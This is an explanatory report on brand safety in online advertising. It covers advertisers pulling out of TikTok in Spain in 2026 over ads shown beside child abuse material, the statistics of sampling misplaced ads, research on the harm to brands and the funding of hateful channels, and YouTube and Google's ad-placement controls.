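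The count of 21 covers several kinds of placement. Some ads ran next to videos of abuse, and some next to posts from accounts that sold such material. Others ran next to ordinary posts by children on which adults had left sexual comments, much as had happened on YouTube in 2017 and 2019. An advertiser would refuse all of these placements, but software would need different information to recognize each kind.

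Maldita.es acknowledged that the account was not typical. Its reporters had been using it for the investigation, and TikTok's recommendations had adapted to what they looked at. By November 5, the feed was showing them this material without a search.

Companies reacted within hours of the advertising article. El Español's *Moeve y Santander, primeras empresas españolas en retirar su publicidad en TikTok* names the energy company Moeve and the bank Santander as the first Spanish companies to withdraw. Both suspended their TikTok campaigns worldwide, according to MarketingNews' *Varias marcas suspenden su publicidad en TikTok tras la investigación de Maldita.es* (2026). The department store group El Corte Inglés and the supermarket chain Eroski also suspended their ads that day. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color described El Corte Inglés as the largest Spanish-owned advertiser of 2025. The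 alarm company Verisure also withdrew.

Spanish news outlets had reported the abuse material four days earlier, but the companies did not see their own names beside it until November 13. All five had ads in Maldita.es's two-hour test, as did Samsung, Apple and Starbucks. A company whose ads happened not to appear in the test had less reason to act, even if it bought its ads in the same way.

Some of the agencies' other clients also paused their TikTok activity, including three at Mediaplus Equmedia and two large advertisers at another agency group, according to Digiday's *Advertisers suspend TikTok activity in response to Spanish CSAM investigation*. Laura Camazón, head of digital at Mediaplus Equmedia, expected her clients to stay away until 2027. "Until we know what's happening, it's better to pause," she said.

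The companies were protesting about more than ad placement. El Español reports that Santander and Moeve wanted guarantees that TikTok could detect and remove the material. Santander also stopped posting videos on its own account, which had 217,000 followers and where ad placement was not an issue. Orain's *Marcas retiran su publicidad de TikTok por los abusos a menores* (2026) reports that the children's charity Aldeas Infantiles ended all its activity on TikTok.

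TikTok said on November 20 that even one instance was too many, but that a preliminary review had found no evidence that it was failing to catch large volumes of abuse material. It also accused Maldita.es of withholding findings that it needed to remove the content. Maldita.es had tested TikTok's handling of reports by flagging a sample of 50 videos. Europa Press' *Un juzgado de Madrid investiga los presuntos casos de abuso sexual infantil* (2026) gives the results:

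| TikTok's response | Videos |
|---|---|
| Removed the video | 5 |
| Blocked it in Spain only | 13 |
| Found no violation | 29 |
| Gave no answer | 3 |

More than half of the 29 videos that TikTok initially cleared came down within 72 hours of the reports. TikTok seems to have judged many of them wrongly at first, although it could have removed them for some other reason. Either way, a complete list of links might not have been enough to get TikTok to remove the material promptly.

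By November 11, two days before the first advertisers withdrew, Spain's data protection agency had opened an inquiry into TikTok but declined a government request to block the app, according to Reuters' *Spanish watchdog opens TikTok probe but denies government demand to block app* (2026). The agency closed the inquiry on November 16 because prosecutors had filed a criminal complaint in Madrid, Bellio reports. By December 1, a Madrid court was investigating.

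Maldita.es then checked whether TikTok had blocked the 26 search terms it had reported. Nineteen still worked, according to Gazzetta.gr's *TikTok*, a Greek report from around the start of December. None of the companies that had publicly suspended their ads appears to have announced a return by then.

### What a screenshot proves

A genuine screenshot proves that a platform's controls failed at least once, which is enough to refute a guarantee. A few months before Media Matters published its screenshots, X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, had said that brands were now "protected from the risk of being next to" toxic content. Even one ad appearing beside such content was evidence against that claim, however hard Media Matters had to work to find it.

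But a screenshot doesn't show how often such placements happen. That would require a random sample of ordinary users' ad views, and for rare placements the sample would have to be enormous. If a share p of all impressions falls beside harmful content, the chance of finding at least one such placement among n random impressions is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Google said in 2017 that the flagged videos accounted for less than one in 100,000 of its top advertisers' impressions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a researcher who viewed 1,000 random ads would have a 1% chance of finding an ad on a flagged video. For a 95% chance, she would need to view about 300,000 ads, which would take almost five weeks of nonstop viewing at one ad every ten seconds.

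X's figures imply a far lower rate. The company said it served 5.5 billion ad impressions on the day in question, and that fewer than 50 ran beside the posts in the Media Matters article. That is less than one in 110 million, so a random sample would need about 330 million ads to have a 95% chance of including one. Researchers therefore use accounts that follow or watch the worst content they can find, and check whether ads still appear.

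This makes harmful placements easier to find but leaves their overall frequency unknown. Suppose an account has a feed full of harmful content. The overall rate is then:

**p = wa + (1 − w)b**

Here w is the share of the platform's impressions that go to accounts like this one, a is the rate of bad placements on those accounts, and b is the rate on all the others. Maldita.es and Media Matters both showed that a was above zero on the platform they tested. Neither test measured w or b. If, hypothetically, a were one in ten, w were one in 100,000, and b were zero, the overall rate would be one in a million.

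X in effect argues that w was close to zero, because hardly anyone but the tester had a feed like the tester's. If its data are right, this is a good argument against treating the screenshots as typical. But X counted only impressions beside the posts in the article, not those beside other pro-Nazi posts, so the rate for pro-Nazi content in general could be much higher than one in 110 million.

TikTok would have a harder time making the same objection. Maldita.es also steered its account, and its 21 ads can't be turned into a rate for ordinary users in Spain. But the videos it found in its wider investigation had more than 48 million views, far more than a few reporters could have produced. Other people were clearly watching this material, and some may have had similar feeds. If an ad ran directly before or after even one in ten of those views, that would make 4.8 million bad placements.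 The one in ten is only an assumption, and many people may have reached the videos through searches, where ads might appear less often.

The platforms could settle the question because they have records of which ads they showed beside which posts. Outsiders can't reconstruct those records from what they see on their own screens, and a figure that a platform calculates about itself during a scandal is hard to trust.

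As in 2017, an advertiser that fears bad publicity may reasonably leave a platform without knowing how often ads appear beside objectionable content. That rate would matter more to a company deciding whether its money regularly supports such content or whether a rival platform would be safer.

### What the withdrawals cost the platforms

Only Twitter suffered a large loss that anyone has measured.

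| Withdrawal | Length | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, November 2017 | No common end date | YouTube up 37% in 2018 |
| YouTube, February 2019 | No common end date | YouTube up 36% in 2019 |
| Facebook, July 2020 | One month for the campaign, longer for some companies | Facebook up 22% in the third quarter of 2020 |
| Twitter and X, from 2022 | More than a year for many large brands | US revenue down at least 55% on the year before in each of the first months under Musk |
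| TikTok in Spain, November 2026 | Apparently continuing in early December | No measured loss |

The YouTube figures come from Alphabet, which first published YouTube's ad revenue in 2020. That revenue might have grown faster without the withdrawals, but a loss big enough to alarm Alphabet's investors would be hard to reconcile with two years of growth above 35%.

The evidence for Facebook is more direct. The ad-tracking firm Pathmatics estimated that the top 100 advertisers spent $221 million on Facebook from July 1 to 29, 2020, compared with $251 million for the top 100 a year earlier. Nine of the 2020 group had publicly announced a pause, and they cut their spending from $26.2 million to about $500,000. But the overall fall of $30 million was less than half a percent of the roughly $7 billion a month Facebook was taking in from advertising worldwide. Even that may overstate the boycott's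 effect, because many companies had already cut their marketing budgets during the pandemic.

Facebook could absorb the loss because its top 100 advertisers accounted for only about 6% of its revenue. Most of the rest came from small and medium-sized businesses, which had less to fear from a campaign aimed at famous brands and often depended on Facebook for sales.

Twitter relied much more on large brands. Before Musk's purchase, about 85% of its ad revenue came from brand advertising, which aims to make a company better known, so a company can pause it without an immediate drop in sales. Twitter's ad revenue was $4.5 billion in 2021, and Bloomberg estimated it at about $2.5 billion for 2023. Some of the decline probably had other causes, including a weak advertising market and Musk's deep cuts to the sales staff.

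Most of X's revenue loss came before the Media Matters screenshots. In November 2023 The New York Times reported, from internal documents, that the advertisers who left after the screenshots could cost X up to $75 million by the end of the year. X put the revenue at risk at $11 million. Disney, IBM, Comcast, Warner Bros. Discovery and Lionsgate began buying again in 2024, but in small amounts. MediaRadar estimated that together they spent less than $3.3 million on X from January to September, compared with $170 million in the same months of 2023. That drop was less than a tenth of the $2 billion in annual revenue X had already lost.

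X's experience suggests that objections to a platform's owner or policies can cost it more than misplaced ads do, at least when it depends on a few large advertisers. A company can ask a platform to fix a misplaced ad, but the companies that left over Musk had no comparable request to make, since he owned X and was not going to leave.

Digiday reports that TikTok earned $9.2 billion from advertising in 2025 across Europe, the UK, Africa and Latin America, and that the company does not publish a figure for Spain. This regional total is the closest available figure, but it is too broad to show a loss from the withdrawals. They would have to cost TikTok $92 million to reduce it by 1%.

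## What misplaced ads cost brands and whom they fund

When an ad runs on an extremist video, the advertiser may lose sales, damage its reputation or help fund the extremist, and any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on ads on a hate preacher's YouTube channel. The ads may bring in more sales than they would have elsewhere, and the company's customers may never learn where the ads ran. The preacher still gets the uploader's usual 55%, or $550.

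An advertiser may want three different things: sales at low cost, an undamaged reputation, and no part in funding content it finds abhorrent. Campaign reports show the sales. Researchers can test the effect on reputation by showing people ads in different surroundings and comparing what they think of the brands. The content's creator gets paid whatever viewers think of the brand, even if they forget the ad.

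### Experiments on viewers

In *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media*, Lee, Kim and Lim (2021) found that even an ad's accidental pairing with offensive content can lead people to believe that the brand approved or overlooked the placement. In two experiments with different types of offensive content, the pairing also made people more inclined to speak badly of the brand to others. The damage appeared only when people found the ad intrusive. This is difficult for advertisers to avoid, because ads that people don't find intrusive may also go unnoticed.

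Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami (2023) surveyed more than 200 decision-makers at companies that spend over $10 million a year on advertising. More than 80% were concerned about brand safety, and they said they would pay nearly 50% more for a guarantee that their ads would appear in safe surroundings. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) cites this paper, among others, as evidence that unsafe surroundings hurt both an ad's effectiveness and the brand's reputation.

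They might be less generous with a real budget. In the earlier invented example, if the newspaper page cost 50% more, $1,000 would buy about 42 conversions worth $833, and the campaign would lose money.

Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018), in *Brand safety*, found almost no damage to brands. They showed eight short videos to each of 200 Americans in a commercial audience laboratory. Two videos were neutral, two violent, two sexual and two about Isis, with one professional and one amateur clip in each pair. The amateur Isis clips came from a research archive of videos that YouTube had removed, but the researchers left out graphic violence to test extremism separately. An unskippable seven-second ad ran before each video, and the researchers varied which ad went with which video.

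Afterwards, participants answered questions about the videos and the ads. The type of video did not affect their attitudes toward the brands, how much they liked the ads or how well they remembered the ads.

An experiment of this size can detect a moderate effect but may miss a small one. If 200 people each rate an ad in two settings, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about:

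**2.8 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.2 standard deviations**

The standard deviation here measures how much the difference between the two ratings varies from person to person. The test would have only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect half as large. In the earlier example, harm worth three quarters of a cent per impression canceled the extremist page's price advantage. Nobody knows how to convert an attitude score into fractions of a cent, so the experiment is good evidence that viewers don't turn sharply against a brand, but it can't show that half a million impressions do no harm.

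Violent and sexual programs seem to weaken the ads that run during them. Bellman and colleagues describe a television experiment in which participants could take up to ten coupons from a selection of 40, including ten for brands advertised during the program. Violent and sexual content made people less likely to choose the advertised brands because they remembered the ads less well. Such scenes probably take up attention that viewers would otherwise give to the ads. The brands lost potential sales mostly because people forgot them, rather than because people blamed them for the program.

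### Why the results differ

The position of the ad probably explains some of the disagreement. In the laboratory, each ad ran before its video, when viewers had nothing to object to yet. In a social media feed, an ad and an offensive post may be on the screen together. YouTube viewers often watch several videos in a row, so an ad that runs before one video also follows another. Bellman and colleagues cite evidence that people need about four minutes to calm down after highly arousing footage. They played 30 seconds of relaxing video before each ad, so they did not test what happens when an ad directly follows something disturbing.

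The kind of content matters too. A newspaper that reports a massacre isn't endorsing it, so readers have little reason to think the advertiser approves. In a 2024 survey of nearly 50,000 adults, Stagwell, an American marketing group, reported that ads next to news stories about politics, inflation and crime did about as well as ads next to business, entertainment and sports stories. Stagwell paid for the research while campaigning to bring advertisers back to news, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the result is plausible, and it matters to publishers, who lose revenue when advertisers avoid grim stories. Advertisers can't infer from it how their ads would do next to posts that praise a massacre.

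Bellman's extremist videos included both professional clips, which were CNN or Al Jazeera footage about Isis, and amateur ones from the archive of removed videos. Someone who sees an ad before a CNN report has no obvious reason to think the brand supports terrorism.

Laboratory participants also watch what researchers give them, whereas people on YouTube mostly choose their own videos. An extremist channel's supporters probably won't think less of a company for advertising there, so an experiment on a cross-section of the public could overstate the harm among the people who see the ad. It could also understate the harm to the brand as a whole, because the people most likely to be angry are those who hear about the ad from a newspaper and would never open the video themselves.

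Many of the studies rely on what people say they think or would do. In a British survey called *In Safe Hands*, which Tenzer described in the trade press, 87% of adults said that brands should be careful where they place ads online. That statement is easy to agree with, and the result doesn't mean that as many adults would change supermarkets over a misplaced ad.

Ahmad, Sen, Eesley and Brynjolfsson came closer to measuring real purchases in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Nature, 2024). They had consumers choose among gift cards from several companies, told some of them that a company's ads appeared on misinformation sites, and let them choose again. The information led some to switch to another company. These consumers had not seen the misplaced ads, so they were in a similar position to someone reading about a brand in The Times.

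A company can combine the two kinds of harm in one estimate:

**expected harm = nh + πL**

Here n is the number of misplaced impressions, and h is the average harm from one person seeing the ad there. π is the chance that somebody publicizes the placement, and L is the loss if that happens. Bellman's results suggest that h is small for ads before videos, while Lee's suggest that it can be larger for intrusive ads on social media. The gift card experiment concerns L.

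Suppose a campaign has 1,000 misplaced impressions, which cost $8 and have no effect on the people who see them (h = 0). If there is a one in 10,000 chance (π) of a scandal that would cost the company $1 million (L), the expected harm is $100, more than 12 times the price of the ads. A company could reasonably avoid these placements for that reason alone. However, the values of π and L here are invented, and a real marketing department would have to guess them too.

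### Large companies on misinformation sites

Ahmad and colleagues also found that companies in many industries helped fund misinformation through ads on sites that published it, and that automated ad platforms made this more common by distributing ads across the web. Most of the company decision-makers they surveyed did not know that their own ads ran on these sites and strongly preferred to avoid it.

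The European Union had already tried to cut off some of this money in June 2022, when it strengthened its Code of Practice on Disinformation. Under this voluntary agreement, platforms and advertising companies promised, among other things, to stop funding disinformation. *Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared the business ties between ad networks and misinformation sites in December 2021 and January 2024.

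The researchers compared two kinds of public files. A website can list the companies that may sell its ad space, and an ad network can list the accounts through which it pays sellers. A site may falsely claim a respectable partner to look legitimate, and a network may falsely claim famous sites to attract customers, so the researchers counted a direct relationship only when it appeared in both files. They could make this comparison for 461 sites.

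Google had stopped working with 51% of the misinformation sites it had worked with, the ad network Lijit with 43% and Amazon with 37%. Six of the nine largest networks had dropped 5.4% or less. The larger cuts were mostly of sites that few people visited. Most of the networks still worked with popular sites, which Papadogiannakis and colleagues defined as the top fifth by traffic, those with more than about 290,000 visits a month. Amazon and Microsoft worked with more of these than before.

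A network that wants to report progress has a reason to cut ties with obscure sites first, since dropping one improves the count as much as dropping a popular site and costs less revenue. The networks may also have had an innocent reason, such as closing inactive accounts. The researchers had no comparison group of sites that the code didn't cover, so they could not show how many relationships would have continued without it.

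To see which ads were running, the researchers built a program that browsed as several invented people in the Netherlands, Greece and the United States. The program first visited ordinary websites so that advertisers would infer each person's interests. It then opened the home page and one randomly chosen inner page of each misinformation site. It found ads on almost 400 sites, including ads from 23 Fortune 500 companies.

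The true number of Fortune 500 companies on these sites is probably higher, since each visit could catch only the ads that won that day's auctions. The researchers could not see how much each company paid. They also labeled whole sites, some of which had only a "mixed" record for accuracy, so some of the ads may have run next to true articles. An advertiser worried only about the content beside its ads might not object to those placements, but an advertiser that doesn't want to fund misinformation might, because the money still goes to the site's owner.

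### What hateful YouTube channels earn

Outsiders can't trace the money on YouTube in the same way, because the company owns the records. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), a study of misinformation on six large platforms, found that no platform would share data on which accounts earned money.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that campaigns against advertising on harmful content, examined 100 English-language YouTube channels that it considered hateful. In *Monetising Hate* (2026), it estimated that they would bring in $13.3 million of ad revenue that year, of which the creators would receive $7.3 million and YouTube $6 million.

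One American commentary channel accounted for about $2.2 million of the total. Reade (2026) reports in *The ad industry knows it's funding online hate* that the channel's host seemed to encourage an arson attack on migrant camps. The other 99 channels would average about $112,000 each, of which the creator would receive roughly $62,000. Some earn much less, such as a British podcast channel that earns its owner about $23,000 a year and YouTube about $19,000 (Breese, 2026, *Ad industry must stop funding hate, whistleblowers warn*).

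GDI's definition of hate speech is broader than YouTube's, and YouTube allows much of what GDI counted. Woods (2026) reports in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* that five language models labeled 19,297 videos and that analysts reviewed 200 of them (about 1%) by hand. Woods, GDI's policy research director, acknowledges that only YouTube can check the revenue estimates against real data. YouTube told Reade that it had not yet seen the report, that it enforces its hate speech ban regardless of a channel's size, and that it would act on any content that broke its rules.

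Whether to host a video and whether to sell ads on it are separate questions, as they were with David Duke's video in 2017. GDI's chief executive, Clare Melford, told Breese that she wants advertisers to control whether their ads appear on hateful videos, but that her organization does not want YouTube to remove the videos unless they are explicitly illegal.

Even if GDI's figure is right, $6 million would be about one dollar in every 10,000 of the $60 billion YouTube took in from ads and subscriptions in 2025. Woods concludes that greed is a poor explanation for weak enforcement. He thinks the more likely reason is that enforcement takes staff time and loses creators' goodwill, while doing nothing does the company little harm. The creators have much more at stake, since $62,000 is a decent salary and the largest channel's owner makes about $1.2 million.

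An advertiser that withdraws its ads stops funding hateful creators, but it is unclear whether they would give up if all the ads disappeared. The Global Disinformation Index (2026) found that some German-language creators of harmful content earned up to €15,000 a month from ads, subscriptions, donations and merchandise combined. A creator with loyal supporters might replace some of the lost ad revenue by asking them for money.

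### Why the spending continues

One reason is that each company's contribution is small. If 10,000 advertisers split GDI's $13.3 million equally, each would pay $1,330 a year, an amount hardly noticeable in a large marketing budget. The ads may also be selling products well.

Some people inside the industry say that agencies have noticed the problem and prefer not to act. On October 27, 2026, an anonymous group of senior advertising executives released a memo through Inside Track, a British non-profit that helps professionals criticize their own industries. Inside Track's *An Abdication of Responsibility* quotes the group's charge that the industry has accepted funding hate as "a cost of doing business." *Anonymous group of ad execs asks for intervention on ad industry's funding* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that the group has between one and two dozen members, who hold or recently held senior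 jobs at agencies, ad technology companies and their parent groups. The group wants the British government to regulate the industry.

The executives' main explanation is profit. They say agencies have an incentive to put clients' money into paid social media because it is "much more profitable than other types of spend," and that clients have "no idea" their ads will run next to racist content. In their view, agencies could jointly demand better controls from the platforms, which depend on advertising, but have chosen not to. One insider with more than 20 years in the business told Reade that colleagues acknowledge the problem in private but change nothing, because fixing it would bring no financial benefit.

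The memo also sets out the industry's usual defense. Agencies say they can't see the whole chain of companies between the advertiser and the page, that hateful content is the platforms' responsibility, and that acting could expose them to retaliation and lawsuits. The memo concedes some truth in each point but says they have become excuses. The defense is stronger than the memo suggests, at least on visibility, since outsiders can't see YouTube's payment records either. But it doesn't explain why an agency would keep recommending a platform whose placements it can't check.

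The claim about profits is hard to verify because its authors are anonymous. There is better evidence that agencies can make money from ad space in ways their clients don't fully see. Under an arrangement called principal media, an agency buys ad space itself, resells it to clients and keeps the margin. That gives it a reason to recommend the space it owns. Jon Mandel, a former agency executive, argued in Digiday's *Overheard* that sellers tend to give agencies poor space for this purpose because they can sell good space elsewhere at a premium. Nick Manning, another critic, said that undisclosed schemes also exist in social media.

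Manning is helping Richard Foster, who is suing his former employer, the advertising group WPP. Foster alleges that WPP's ad-buying arm kept rebates from media companies as undisclosed profit instead of passing them on to clients, and that he lost his job for objecting. According to AdExchanger's *WPP Forced Into An Awkward Disclosure; CRM Media*, WPP says he is a disgruntled former employee who never identified anything illegal. A victory for Foster would make the memo's account of agencies' incentives more believable, but it would not prove that agencies steer money toward hateful content, because the case is about rebates.

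Advertisers are sometimes partly to blame. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* describes how years of pressure from clients to cut fees pushed agencies toward principal media. Procter & Gamble refuses to buy this way, but other advertisers accept it and will take less detailed reports on where their ads ran if the price is low enough.

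## Controls inside YouTube and Google's ad system

Advertisers depend mostly on Google to restrict where their YouTube ads run, or even to find out where they have run. Many of Google's current controls go back to promises it made in March 2017, during the boycott.

### The promises of March 2017

On March 21, Schindler's *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (2017) announced new content rules, settings and staff. Google would remove ads from more content that attacks people for their race, religion or gender. It would also tighten its checks so that ads ran only on videos by legitimate members of the YouTube Partner Program, which gives creators a share of ad revenue.

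| Safeguard | Who decides | On what information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter content rules | Google | What its software and staff detect in a video or on a site | Before the ad runs, if Google has classified the content |
| Safer default settings | Google, unless the advertiser opts for more content | The same classification | Before |
| Account-wide exclusions | The advertiser | The names of sites and channels it already objects to | Before |
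| Video-level reports | The advertiser | Google's record of where the ads ran | After |
| Faster escalation | Google, following a complaint | A placement that somebody has found | After |
| More reviewers | Google | The video or page itself | Before or after |

The stricter rules and safer defaults could prevent a bad placement only if Google had categorized the video correctly, which L'Oréal said Google had failed to do. Account-wide exclusions let advertisers ban a channel from all their campaigns at once, but did not help against channels they had never heard of.

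Some advertisers could already get reports that listed individual videos, and Schindler promised to extend these to all advertisers. A large campaign may run on more videos than anyone could watch, but an agency can search the list for suspicious titles. Google's help page for the current version, *About the “Where ads showed” report*, warns advertisers not to treat the list as exhaustive.

Schindler also said that Google would soon resolve complaints about placements "in less than a few hours." How much this helps depends on how long a placement goes unnoticed. If a video carries v ads an hour, somebody finds it after d hours, and Google then takes r hours to act, the total is:

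**misplaced impressions = v(d + r)**

Suppose a video carries 100 ads an hour and a journalist finds it after 30 days. If Google takes 24 hours to act, 74,400 ads will have run on the video. If it takes three hours, 72,300 will have run, only 3% fewer. A quick response is still worthwhile once a scandal is in the news, but most of the ads have run by then.

Schindler did not say how many new reviewers there would be. They would check "questionable content" with help from machine learning, a smaller job than searching all of YouTube for extremist videos.

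### Which channels can earn ad revenue

Google first tried to keep out bad channels by requiring them to have a minimum audience. Tubefilter (2018) dates the first such rule to April 2017, when YouTube began requiring 10,000 lifetime views. The threshold was low enough that a single pro-Isis video from The Times' first investigation, *Beautiful Nasheed*, exceeded it with more than 115,000 views.

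In January 2018, Google announced that it would stop judging channels purely on views and would also consider their size, audience engagement and creators' behavior (Google, 2018). New channels would need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing within the past year. Existing channels had until February 20 to meet the same standard (YouTube, 2018). The company said it wanted to deal with "spammers, impersonators, and other bad actors," according to Business Insider.

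The new threshold was much higher. If the average view lasts four minutes, 10,000 views amount to 667 hours, so a channel needed six times as much viewing as before and had to get it within a year.

| Rule | What a channel needs for ad revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | 10,000 lifetime views |
| January 2018 | 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in 12 months |
| July 2026 | 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours in 12 months or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days |
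| Announced for new applicants | 8,000 hours in 365 days or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days |

YouTube doesn't count time spent watching Shorts, its short vertical videos, in the Shorts feed toward the 4,000 hours. A channel can join the program earlier, with 500 subscribers, but YouTube doesn't share ad revenue with it until it has 1,000. The higher thresholds in the last row are part of changes for 2027. YouTube describes them as a way to keep pace with the site's growth, and they won't affect creators who are already members.

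An audience requirement mostly deters people who open a channel and copy other people's videos, hoping to make some money before YouTube notices. It does much less to stop an extremist with a following. *Beautiful Nasheed* alone would have supplied 4,000 hours of viewing if people watched it for an average of just over two minutes, although those hours would have had to fall within a year and the channel would also have needed 1,000 subscribers.

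YouTube therefore has to catch popular extremists at the next step, when it reviews channels against its policies, both when they apply and afterwards. If the 100 channels that the Global Disinformation Index called hateful in 2026 were earning ad revenue, as it estimated, they had presumably passed this review. That may reflect the Index's broader definition of hate speech more than a failure to apply YouTube's rules.

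The thresholds also protect advertisers less than Schindler's announcement suggested. Ballard and colleagues note that YouTube may run ads on videos whose creators are not in the program, and keep all the revenue. Ads may therefore still appear on channels too small to qualify.

### What Google's software decides, and what advertisers can choose

YouTube also decides which individual videos can carry ads. According to Google's description of an audit of the system, machine-learning software analyzes uploads, and YouTube's policies determine which are eligible. Ballard and colleagues write that YouTube reviews the channels in its program both automatically and by hand. It can flag a video for nudity, violence, hateful content or its treatment of a sensitive event, and stop ads from running on it. Removing or limiting ads on a video or channel is called demonetization. Some creators turn off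 ads on risky videos themselves.

The advertiser then chooses how much of the remaining content to accept. Google offers three levels, which it used to call expanded, standard and limited inventory. In 2026 it renamed the first two "maximum" and "moderate." These examples come from Google's *About content exclusions for Video campaigns*:

| Content | Maximum | Moderate | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
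| Violence in a video game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Music video with frequent profanity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong profanity throughout a comedy or documentary | Yes | No | No |
| Sports accident with a serious injury | Yes | No | No |

Google says it excludes, at every level, videos that discuss terrorism or a current war or tragedy, except those from authoritative news sources. To apply this rule, its software has to recognize both a video's subject and the kind of source it comes from. The rule would treat the CNN footage and the amateur clips in Bellman's experiment very differently.

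The levels are also less clearly defined than the table suggests. According to Google's help page for ordinary Google Ads accounts, the middle level allows news and educational videos containing demeaning words. According to Google's *Brand suitability*, the equivalent page for its Display & Video 360 buying tool, the middle level excludes them. The two tools may work differently, or one page may be out of date, so an agency that uses both can't tell from the instructions what the middle level means.

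Google later let advertisers avoid the unclassified uploads that ISBA had complained about in 2017. Its content labels, which work like film ratings, included one for material that was "not yet labeled," and advertisers could exclude that material. But Google stopped applying these labels to YouTube ads in September 2024, according to *Coming soon*, its announcement for Display & Video 360 users. The inventory levels remain, but Google doesn't explain in its help pages how they apply to a video that its software hasn't finished classifying.

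### The default changes back

Many advertisers never change the default setting, so it can matter more than the range of choices. In 2017 Schindler promised a "safer default" that would exclude potentially objectionable content unless a brand opted in. Google loosened the default in 2026. PPC News Feed's *Content Suitability Options Renamed for Video Campaigns* (2026) reproduces Google's email telling customers that accounts that had never chosen a level would switch to maximum inventory from May.

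The help pages mostly support this. For Display & Video 360, Google listed standard inventory as the default in March 2026 and maximum inventory in June. The page for Google Ads accounts still listed standard as the default in September, but it mixed old and new names, so Google had probably not finished updating it.

The switch doesn't return advertisers to the conditions of early 2017, because Google excludes terrorist content it recognizes even at the maximum level. Most of what the new default adds is swearing, gore and sexual themes, which some companies will accept. But companies that have never opened the settings page now have their ads shown with the content that Schindler said advertisers might prefer to avoid, and they are unlikely to notice.

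Google has an argument for broad settings, which is that they are cheaper. Google's *Mastering Media Responsibility Across AI-Powered Campaigns*, a guide for advertisers, estimates how much different restrictions can raise the CPM:

| Restriction | Possible rise in CPM |
|---|---|
| Limited inventory instead of moderate | More than 35% |
| Excluding types of video such as live streams | More than 60% |
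| Excluding more than five themes, such as politics or religion | More than 40% |

In the earlier invented example, a 35% rise would cut the value of the newspaper campaign's conversions from $1,250 to $926, less than the $1,000 the campaign cost. So a company with thin margins may not be able to afford the strictest level, even if it would prefer to use it.

Google doesn't explain how it made these estimates, and it benefits when advertisers accept more of its ad space. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because advertisers with tight limits compete for fewer placements. Google advises advertisers to choose the broadest setting they consider safe, so that its software can find the cheapest conversions.

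### Where the settings don't apply

Of these settings, only the inventory level works in YouTube's home feed, according to Google's *About content suitability*. On Shorts, advertisers can't exclude keywords or types of video. None of the settings works in Gmail. Google warns that its exclusions may give limited coverage in some feeds and apps, and that it can't guarantee they will catch everything.

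On an ordinary YouTube page, the settings apply to the main video, so they would have missed the predatory comments of 2017 and 2019.

When a company sponsors a particular channel, Google bypasses most of the company's exclusions and raises a limited inventory setting to moderate. Google's reasoning is that the company has already picked the content and that broad exclusions could stop the ads from running. This is mostly sensible, but the company has approved only the channel, which may later upload a video the company would have refused.

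### The Advertiser Safety Error Rate

Google measures its own failures with a figure called the Advertiser Safety Error Rate. It is the percentage of ad impressions that run on content that breaks the rules:

**error rate = impressions on violating content ÷ all impressions × 100%**

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry group that wrote shared standards for advertisers and platforms, authorized the measure. Because it counts impressions, one popular video can affect it more than thousands of obscure ones. Unlike the estimate Schindler gave during the boycott, the measure also includes placements that no advertiser has noticed, if Google finds them.

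In its guide for advertisers, Google claims 99% effectiveness for brand safety on YouTube in 2025, citing internal data. If up to 1% of impressions fail, a campaign of 100 million impressions could have up to a million bad placements. Schindler's 2017 estimate implies fewer than 1,000. However, the two figures measure different things, and 99% may be a cautious minimum.

The main outside check on this system is the Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body that audits how media companies measure their audiences and ads. It first accredited YouTube for brand safety in 2021 (Frischman, 2025, *YouTube receives continued MRC brand safety accreditation*). Google says the auditors examined its software and policies, met its brand safety staff and looked at how it evaluates content in different languages.

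The MRC's latest decision dates from May 28, 2026. Its board renewed the accreditation for ads that run before or during YouTube videos and extended it to Shorts for the first time, the MRC's chief executive wrote in a letter to Google (Ivie, 2026). The accreditation covers the three inventory levels and the error rate for YouTube as a whole. It excludes live streams, YouTube Kids, the large ad at the top of the homepage, and video discovery ads, which appear among suggested videos and search results.

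The accreditation also leaves out Google video partners, the outside websites and apps where Google runs video ads. In a message published by the research firm Adalytics, the MRC's Ron Pinelli acknowledged that the MRC had not spelled out this exclusion and should be more explicit (*Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*). The 2026 letter does state that ads outside YouTube are excluded.

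Google's 99% claim goes beyond the MRC's accreditation because it also covers live streams and feeds. Google also makes the accreditation sound stronger than it is. In *YouTube earns industry's first MRC accreditation for short-form video*, Google told advertisers that the accreditation "assures" them that their campaigns are running near appropriate content. Ivie's letter confirms that Google's service complies with industry standards and with the procedures Google described. It doesn't give an error rate, and a rate for the whole platform would reveal little about one company's campaign anyway.

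### An outside test on conspiracy videos

From June to October 2021, Ballard and colleagues tested the system from the outside. Their program repeatedly visited videos from 818 channels that spread conspiracy theories or shared an audience with channels that did. It also visited mainstream videos that YouTube recommended to new users. It ran on computers in Iowa and Oregon and recorded at most one ad per visit.

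Ads appeared on the conspiracy videos at 16% of the rate on mainstream videos. The researchers attributed part of the gap to demonetization, so YouTube's controls seem to have had a substantial effect. But other differences between the groups could have contributed. The mainstream group came from YouTube's recommendations, and the conspiracy channels may have included more that were too small to qualify for ad revenue.

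The remaining ads were worse. An ad on a conspiracy video was 10.7 times as likely to be predatory or deceptive as an ad on a mainstream video. The two findings together give the number of such ads per visit:

**0.16 × 10.7 ≈ 1.7**

A person watching conspiracy videos would have seen about 70% more predatory ads per video than a person watching mainstream ones, despite seeing far fewer ads in total. The researchers could not tell whether the predatory advertisers had targeted these videos or Google's software had learned that viewers there responded to their ads.

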